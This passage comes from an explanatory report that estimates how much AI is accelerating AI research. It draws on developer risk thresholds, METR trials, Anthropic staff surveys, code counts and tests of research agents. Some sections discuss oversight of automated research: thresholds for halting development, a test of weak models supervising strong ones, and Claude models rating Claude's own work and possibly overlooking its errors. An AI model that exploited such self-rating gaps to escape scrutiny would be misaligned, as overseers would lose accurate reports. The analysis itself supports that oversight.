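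The same essay also argues that both indicators come too late. The leading indicator requires AI that already does research better than the best people, and a great deal of progress could happen before anyone can confirm that the lagging one has been met. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress, and six months would bring two and a half years' worth.

The proposed alternative is to halt development when METR's time horizon at 50% reliability, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. That rule is much clearer, but applying it would require building tests that take skilled people months to complete. The time horizon also measures what AI can do on its own, so research could speed up a great deal before the rule triggered a halt.

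### The multiples in common units

The next table converts the thresholds into the units used for forecasts. The conversion assumes that the pace of progress doubled in early 2024 and stayed at that level until AI began to help significantly. The last column assumes that software accounts for half of progress and that compute keeps growing at the same rate as in the reference period. The table includes METR's survey question for comparison.

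| Threshold | Overall acceleration | Reference period | Multiple of the 2018–2024 pace | Software progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 2x | 2018–2024 | 2x | 3x |
| METR's survey | 3x | 2018–2024 | 3x | 5x |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 2x | Fastest period without significant AI help | About 4x | 3x |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5x | 2024 | About 10x | 9x |

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder makes software progress 5 times as fast, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes it 25 times as fast. AI would thus reach Anthropic's current threshold before the superhuman coder milestone, and OpenAI's threshold between the two milestones.

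The chip supply could widen the gap between the two companies' thresholds. If labour and compute contribute equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, Anthropic's threshold requires a researcher uplift of 9x and OpenAI's requires 81x. If chips and researchers are harder to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.67, Anthropic's threshold requires about 40x. OpenAI's can't be reached without extra chips in that case, because even unlimited labour can only quadruple research effort.

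The alternative tests, whether AI can replace a company's researchers or whether the company has built a superhuman AI research scientist, can't be converted into a specific speedup. A company with such AI might progress twice or twenty times as fast, depending on how many chips it had for experiments.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models the company had up to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic's best tests of individual tasks had become too easy for the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's position that AI was making its research significantly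 faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97x and 2x to matter in practice, even though 1.97x falls below the threshold.

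METR had already found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because research can speed up well before AI can replace the researchers.

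The next day, Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted findings. In her summary of the policy, the threshold is crossed when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Both conditions seem to be met in METR's companion assessment, which found that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

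Her conclusion is less secure under the policy's full wording, which also requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. If AI accounts for about 80% of a twofold acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone contributes only about 1.7x, which is less than a doubling. However, METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest extended period without significant AI help. Brinsa reports that METR warned a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger. But Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in 2025, and removing the effect of that help would lower the baseline and raise the measured acceleration.

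Anthropic can avoid some of these difficulties because its policy lets it act on what it expects. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended its prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner considers the two statements compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

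The distinction affects what Anthropic must do next. It must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if a particular model is highly capable, and by the company's own assessment Mythos 5.2 isn't. Its promise to delay development if it has a clear lead also covers models that it will "imminently develop", so that promise could already apply, depending on how close Anthropic believes its competitors are.

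Outsiders can't easily check the determination. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

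### Why two or five

Anthropic has a threshold because faster AI research could bring other dangerous capabilities before anyone is ready for them. That is a good reason to watch for acceleration, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 2x rather than 1.5x or 3x, and the policy contains no calculation that does. OpenAI's threshold of one fifth looks like a similar round number, and both figures seem more like conventions than results from a forecasting model.

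In the growth models, whether progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much each new model adds to research productivity, not on the current speed. A company at 1.3x could therefore reach that point while a company at 2x falls short of it. Anthropic allows for this by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. But the trend is harder to measure than the current pace, and there is no agreement on how much evidence would be enough.

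A multiple could still be useful as a warning, even if nothing special happens when a company reaches it. How much warning it gives depends on how far away the dangerous milestone is. If the milestone is four years away at the ordinary pace, a company that reaches 2x and stays there has two years to prepare, and one that reaches 5x and stays there has less than 10 months. If the pace instead doubles every year after that, the times fall to about 15 months and 8 months. To choose a multiple that gave 18 months' notice, for example, a developer would first have to estimate how far away the milestone is.

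## Experiments on how much AI speeds up technical work

A randomised trial can separate AI's effect on the pace of work from other influences, though only on a small scale. When people or tasks are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, any difference in working time too large to be luck is due to the AI. METR has run the best-known of these trials, which measure task speed-up.

### A slowdown in early 2025

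*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who contributed to open-source projects averaging over a million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took two hours on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

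Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a speed-up of 0.84x. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, a speed-up of about 1.3x. After the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, or 1.25x, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%, both speed-ups of more than 1.6x.

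The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with or without AI, but they were wrong about how much AI would change the time a task took. That difference is harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both ways. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that it was therefore faster.

Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings to see where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add less, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. AI might have helped much more on a new project or with unfamiliar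 code.

Earlier trials found large gains in such settings. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a review of AI in software engineering, cites one in which programmers completed a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI. It also cites three field experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, mostly among less experienced staff. But people can complete more tasks without getting more done, for example by splitting one change into two. METR avoided this problem by having the programmers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

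METR's trial had only 16 participants, so its result may not hold for other programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, assumed that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%, and found that another trial could plausibly show AI more than doubling programmers' speed or cutting it to a third. The evidence that programmers overestimated how much AI helped them is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down, because their belief in a 1.25x speed-up would have been wrong even if AI had made no difference.

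### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results that forecasters now cite as 1.04x to 1.2x. The table converts the results of both trials into speed-ups.

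| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Speed-up | Confidence interval for the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | 0.84x | 0.72x–0.98x |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | 1.22x | 0.92x–1.61x |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 47 | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x–1.18x |

Both intervals in the follow-up include 1x, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true speed-ups were probably higher, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks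 that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

The first trial had some of this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

The missing tasks alone probably can't turn 1.2x into a very large speed-up. If the programmers held back a quarter of their work, and AI would have done all of it instantly, a 1.2x speed-up on the rest would give an overall speed-up of 1.6x. To get to 4x, the average that Anthropic's staff later reported with a stronger model, the programmers would have had to hold back 70% of their work. METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of tasks. But this calculation leaves out the people who refused to take part, who may have been the heaviest users of AI.

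Some programmers also dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. If people drop the tasks that would take longest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Timing single tasks also works poorly when programmers run several AI agents at once. Suppose four tasks would each take a programmer an hour by hand, but 90 minutes with four agents working in parallel. Every task looks slower, but the programmer finishes all four in 90 minutes instead of four hours, which is 2.7 times as fast. Participants who switched to other work while an agent was running told METR they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

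METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models appear to speed programmers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The claim about the speed-up relies heavily on conversations with participants, whose impressions were badly wrong in the first trial. METR calls the new data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

### Comparing two models from 2026

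One solution is to give everyone the same task and let everyone use AI, so that nobody can hold back tasks or has to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the more capable Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model.

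Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is the gain over Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. The speed-up over working without AI would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 gave no gain, and about 2.7x if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast.

The 1.8x may also depend on the eight-hour limit. Easy improvements to a program tend to come first, so the Opus 4.6 group may have made nearly all its progress by the sixth hour. If so, the speed-up would be only about 1.4x when measured against six hours. On the other hand, Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits affected this task, Anthropic's researchers could gain more from an unrestricted version.

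Even a perfectly measured result would apply only to one kind of work, and one whose results are unusually easy to check.

### Why a 52-fold faster program doesn't make research 52 times faster

Anthropic tests its models on a similar task, which they do without human help. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

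These figures measure how fast the finished program runs, whereas a task speed-up measures how much sooner someone finishes the work. Converting one into the other requires knowing how long a person would take to reach 52x. The human comparison only covers the time needed to reach 4x, and later gains could take much longer to find. The results still show that Claude now finds far better optimisations than a person is likely to find in a working day.

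The 52x speedup also depends on how slow the code was at the start. Companies that spend heavily on training have a strong incentive to optimise their own code. If their engineers had already made a program 40 times as fast as a simple first version, a model that reached 52x from the same starting point would improve on their work by only 1.3x.

Training code is also only part of research. If researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for programs that AI can make 52 times as fast, and nothing else changes, their research speeds up by about 1.1x overall, by Amdahl's law. Faster code could help more if it let the company run more experiments on the same chips, but someone would still have to choose experiments worth running. Anthropic's test leaves out that choice because the company sets the goal and the measure of success in advance.

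Anthropic has also tested Claude on the less restricted problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Claude agents proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and shared their findings with one another. A score of 0% meant performing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% after a week. The agents scored 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

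This was a much broader test than speeding up one program, and the agents did far better than the people, but they also worked many more hours than two people can in a week. Humans had chosen the problem and created the scoring system. The winning methods also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and a method is useful to a company only if it works in the models the company sells.

### Research questions without a score

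Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research questions with no score to guide them. They used the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it has seen before. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on these questions, and they judged the agents' results.

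Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for chips. It did all the engineering and had no help with the research. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The study's organisers fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts.

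The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the writing nearly impossible to understand and the conclusions unsupported. One author called the reasoning in the second project "proof by example" because the agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and, when they failed, concluded that there was no signal to find.

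The agents' first ideas had been reasonable, and the authors recognised some from their own early work, but the agents handled failed experiments badly. The agent on the persona project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often after tests on small or artificial data sets, and never returned to any of them although it had more than four days left. An AI reviewer built into the system repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

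Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This time the agent found a realistic data set, but it spent nearly all its money in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had little left to test its best idea properly, and it again produced no new contribution.

Two questions are a small sample. The judges knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help. They published the expert reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and surveyed twelve collaborators before the results were in. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering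 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The experiment tested whether AI could replace researchers, not how much it could speed them up. A researcher who checked in twice a day might have kept the agents from giving up too early while still leaving them all the engineering. That could raise the researcher's output considerably, even though the papers the agents produced alone were worthless.

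How much the failures matter for AI progress also depends on what kind of research drives it. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI is much better at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

Tests of other models also suggest that AI can't yet replace researchers. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

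### From single tasks to a whole company

A trial can establish that AI changed how long a defined task takes. But people with AI also choose different tasks, and METR showed in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) that this can make three measures of uplift differ: the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in the value of the work.

Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a tool in two hours that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. The speed-up is 10x, but she would never have spent 20 hours on this tool, because it is only as useful as four hours of her usual work. The gain in value is therefore 2x. A trial restricted to tasks she already did before she had AI would miss this gain, and asking how much faster she built the tool would overstate it fivefold.

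Faster individual work can also create delays elsewhere. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who analysed records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more code and 23% more requests to add code to their products, but their completion rate for planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change.

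Code review seems to have offset much of the gain. The time from submitting a change to adding it to the product rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the companies could have affected the results. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't rule out a modest one, and most of the data predate the strongest models of 2026.

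AI might do more of the reviewing as well. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the estimate is a good reason to add AI review to human review. But AI review saves engineers time only if they can safely review less themselves.

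## What developers report from inside: staff surveys, code counts and automation shares

AI developers can observe their own research teams for months as they use models that outsiders can't yet try. Anthropic has asked its staff how much AI helps them, counted the code they produce and estimated how much of the work Claude leads. These figures cover whole teams instead of single tasks. But no team works without AI for comparison, and the company chooses what to measure and publish.

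### Anthropic's staff surveys

In August 2025, employees told Anthropic that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. The company has since asked staff similar questions about several new models, often for the system card, a document on capabilities and risks that it publishes with each model. The table gives every answer as an uplift, so a 50% boost appears as 1.5x.

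| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models then in use | Engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Selected heavy users | 1.25x (median) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | 2x (median), over 3x (mean) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 employees in research teams | 4x (median) |
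| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Employees, informally | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | Informal Slack polls | About 12x (average) |

The last figure means staff thought a month's work would have taken them a year without AI. The Indian Express describes it as double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which is where the 6x comes from.

The series rises steeply overall, but with some drops. The September figure is lower than the August one, although the model was newer and the respondents were heavy users. The mean also fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With only 16 people, one high answer can move the mean considerably. Answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x, and without the highest, the mean would fall from 2.5x to about 2.2x.

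The March poll is much larger than the February one and has the clearest question. Anthropic asked how much people produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The question therefore excludes extra tools that people build only because AI makes them easy to build. The poll is probably the source of the 4x that Daniel Kokotajlo uses as the high end of his evidence on coding uplift, although it asked about all of a person's output, not only code.

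Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. In a footnote, it says many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or exactly what the question meant, and it cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

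Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the 4x applied to all work, Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI and employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. If it turned out to be real, the author's median forecast for the time until an Automated Coder (AC) would fall from four years to about 1.3.

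Technical workers in a broader survey by METR (2026), published in May, reported smaller gains. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. They therefore thought the increase in value had more than tripled in a year, from 30% to 100%, but expected it to grow by only half, to 150%, over the next. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

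### METR's criticisms, and whether the trend survives them

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, contains the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's surveys. It concerns the 16-person survey on Opus 4.6, not the later poll of 130 people. Because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests, the company had used the 16-person survey as its main evidence that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher.

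METR considered two of the problems significant. The first was the choice of answers. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. The second was calibration, or how well people's estimates match reality. METR's trials had made it doubt that staff could judge AI's effect on their work, and it had even less confidence in their guesses about the limits of a model they had hardly used.

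METR rated the small sample and the framing as minor problems. Employees read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but thought that people might find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form.

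Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the company had counted the missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this judgment largely on its own tests and on months of public use. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

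The framing and the follow-up would make AI look less capable. Answers to the productivity questions probably err in the other direction, since participants in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Employees could therefore both overstate how much AI helps them today and understate how close it is to replacing them.

METR was harsher about the October polls. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, it treated the 12x figure as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. If everyone writes experiments 12 times as fast, for example, they may all be waiting for the same chips.

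One could reply that exaggerating by a constant factor wouldn't affect the doubling time. The reported gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 3 in March to 11 in October, doubling every 3.7 months. Kokotajlo's forecast of full coding automation in 2028 assumes a doubling time of five months, so on this reading uplift is growing faster than he expects.

But Anthropic didn't repeat the same survey. The March figure is a median, while the October one is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. If the October answers were as skewed as those for Opus 4.6, their median would be about 8x, and the doubling time would be 5.5 months. The quality of the answers may also have changed. If employees reported twice the true gain in March and four times the true gain in a quick Slack poll in October, the true uplift rose from 2.5x to 3.75x, and the true gain had a doubling time of eight months.

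Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by asking the same people the same question every few months. The existing surveys are good evidence that staff find each generation of models more useful than the last, but they don't reliably measure how fast uplift is growing.

### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic counts the code its engineers merge, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The amount the typical engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa reports that it reached 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

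Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share is probably higher. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, Claude would account for seven eighths of the eightfold total, or 87.5%. A share of 80% would mean that engineers now write 60% more by hand, which is hard to believe when they leave most of the coding to Claude. Anthropic also says in a footnote that its records miss some of Claude's code, and that the code not credited to Claude includes files that other programs generate automatically.

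Anthropic says that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. One online commenter doubted that this is enough, since a number can still become a target if the company publishes it and journalists repeat it.

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. He began with the Cobb-Douglas function

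Y = q_n^β · q_o^(1 − β)

where Y is a researcher's output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, this reduces to METR's formula for researcher uplift, M^β, which gives 2.8x when β is one half.

He chose one half because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people what seemed reasonable, and he acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. The result depends heavily on this choice, since the uplift would be 1.9x if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3x if it took 70%.

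Kwa then allowed for researchers changing how they spend their time. When coding becomes faster, they might do more of it because it now pays better, or less of it because other work has become the bottleneck. Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, here between code and all other work. The more general function is

Y = (β · q_n^ρ + (1 − β) · q_o^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

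Code output and coding speed are no longer the same thing. If g is how many times faster people write code and U is researcher uplift, then

U = (β · g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

When σ = 2 and β = 1/2, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes M = g²/U. Setting M to 8 gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is about 4.8 and U is about 2.9. Researchers produce 8 times as much code because they write it 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time on it, up from 50%.

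At σ = 0.5, by contrast, researchers write code 23 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time on it, because their other work now limits their progress. This also produces 8 times as much code, and U is about 2.75. The uplift therefore hardly depends on σ, even though researchers divide their time very differently in the two cases. The code count also rules out the extreme case in which more code is useless without more of everything else, because researchers would then have no reason to write more than twice as much code as before, however fast AI made them.

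This stability is partly luck. To a first approximation, σ has no effect on the estimate when code output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to the 8-fold rise used here. If output had risen 20-fold, the two values of σ would give 3.4x and 6.0x. If the trend continues, code output will be more than 10 times the old level by the end of June 2026, so the method should become less precise as the count grows.

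### Whether eight times the code is worth eight times as much

All of these results assume that a line of code written today is as useful as one written before AI. Kwa considered several ways this assumption could fail. One is that AI may speed up throwaway scripts far more than code that an expensive training run depends on. He modelled this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds and assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of the coding time, low-stakes code becomes about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, which gives a researcher uplift of 2.5x.

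AI also tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten programmers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use it. The interval is wide, and the models were much older. Kwa used a central figure of 1.83, which he called sketchy. It cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. He doubted that wordiness could explain much more of the increase. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. Most of the growth came later, and he had heard that the newer models weren't much wordier.

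Some of the new code may have little value. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People may also spend more time coding than they should because it has become fun.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gave these problems more weight. He agreed that a twofold uplift for a single researcher was plausible, but objected to inferring so much from one metric. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, researchers produce only about 2.5 times as much real code. The table shows what each set of assumptions implies if coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

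| Assumption about the eightfold increase | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| All code equally useful, σ from 0.5 to 2 | 2.75x–2.9x |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code less | 2.3x–2.7x |
| The same, with code 1.83 times as long | 1.8x–2.1x |
| Rush's discount, with the Cobb-Douglas function | 1.6x |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2x. Other people at METR disagree. Commenters also objected that much of the new code may belong to products such as Claude Code, which can bring Anthropic money and customers without making its next model arrive sooner. Kwa accepts that the research gain would be smaller if the extra code came from people who don't do research. A programmer in the discussion said his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

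These doubts all suggest the estimate is too high, but Kwa's assumption that AI speeds up only coding could make it too low. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, his 2.8x figure would rise to 3.2x.

The code counts provide a rough check on the surveys. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, uplift is the square root of the product of two numbers, the increase in code output and the increase in productivity on everything else. Code output in the first quarter of 2026 was 5.8 times the old level, so the 4x uplift that staff reported in March would require everything else to be 2.8 times as productive. An uplift of 12x would require everything else to be nearly 5 times as productive, even if code output had increased 30-fold. Anthropic says that its gains come mainly from carrying out engineering work, not from research judgment, so both survey figures look too high if they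 refer to all of a researcher's work.

Kwa's estimate is of the uplift to labour, but research also depends on compute. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that research speed is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8x labour uplift would speed up research by about 1.8x, and doubling research speed would take a 3.5x uplift. That would put AI's contribution at Anthropic in mid-2026 a little below a doubling of research speed and well below a doubling of overall progress, which also comes partly from larger training runs.

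AI's contribution alone can be a misleading measure of risk. Under the same formula, if compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would go about 5 times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, and a Claude model could miss the same errors as the one it is rating or give that model's work too much credit. Having people independently rate a random sample would show how large the problem is.

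Even a perfectly rated share doesn't determine how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose a team completes 100 projects a year and Claude leads 26 of them, so the index would be 26%. If people would have completed only the other 74 without AI, the team is 1.35 times as productive. If Claude's projects are also worth half as much as the rest, the team is less than 1.2 times as productive. But if all the projects are worth the same and AI also helps with those that people lead, so that without it they would have finished only 37 of the 74, the team is 2.7 times as productive.

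The last case is probably closest to what happens at Anthropic. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting them, not through fully autonomous contributions. The index leaves out most of that assistance.

The index can also rise suddenly without a sudden rise in ability. If Claude goes from doing 40% of the work on a typical project to 60%, many projects will pass from "assists" to "leads" within a few months, although Claude's contribution has grown by only half. The index is more useful as a sign of where people are giving up control. Research can keep accelerating without limit only if people's share of the work keeps shrinking, and a survey of their productivity doesn't measure that share.

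Anthropic also measures how often Claude finishes what people ask of it. A Claude model reads records of coding sessions and counts each one as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

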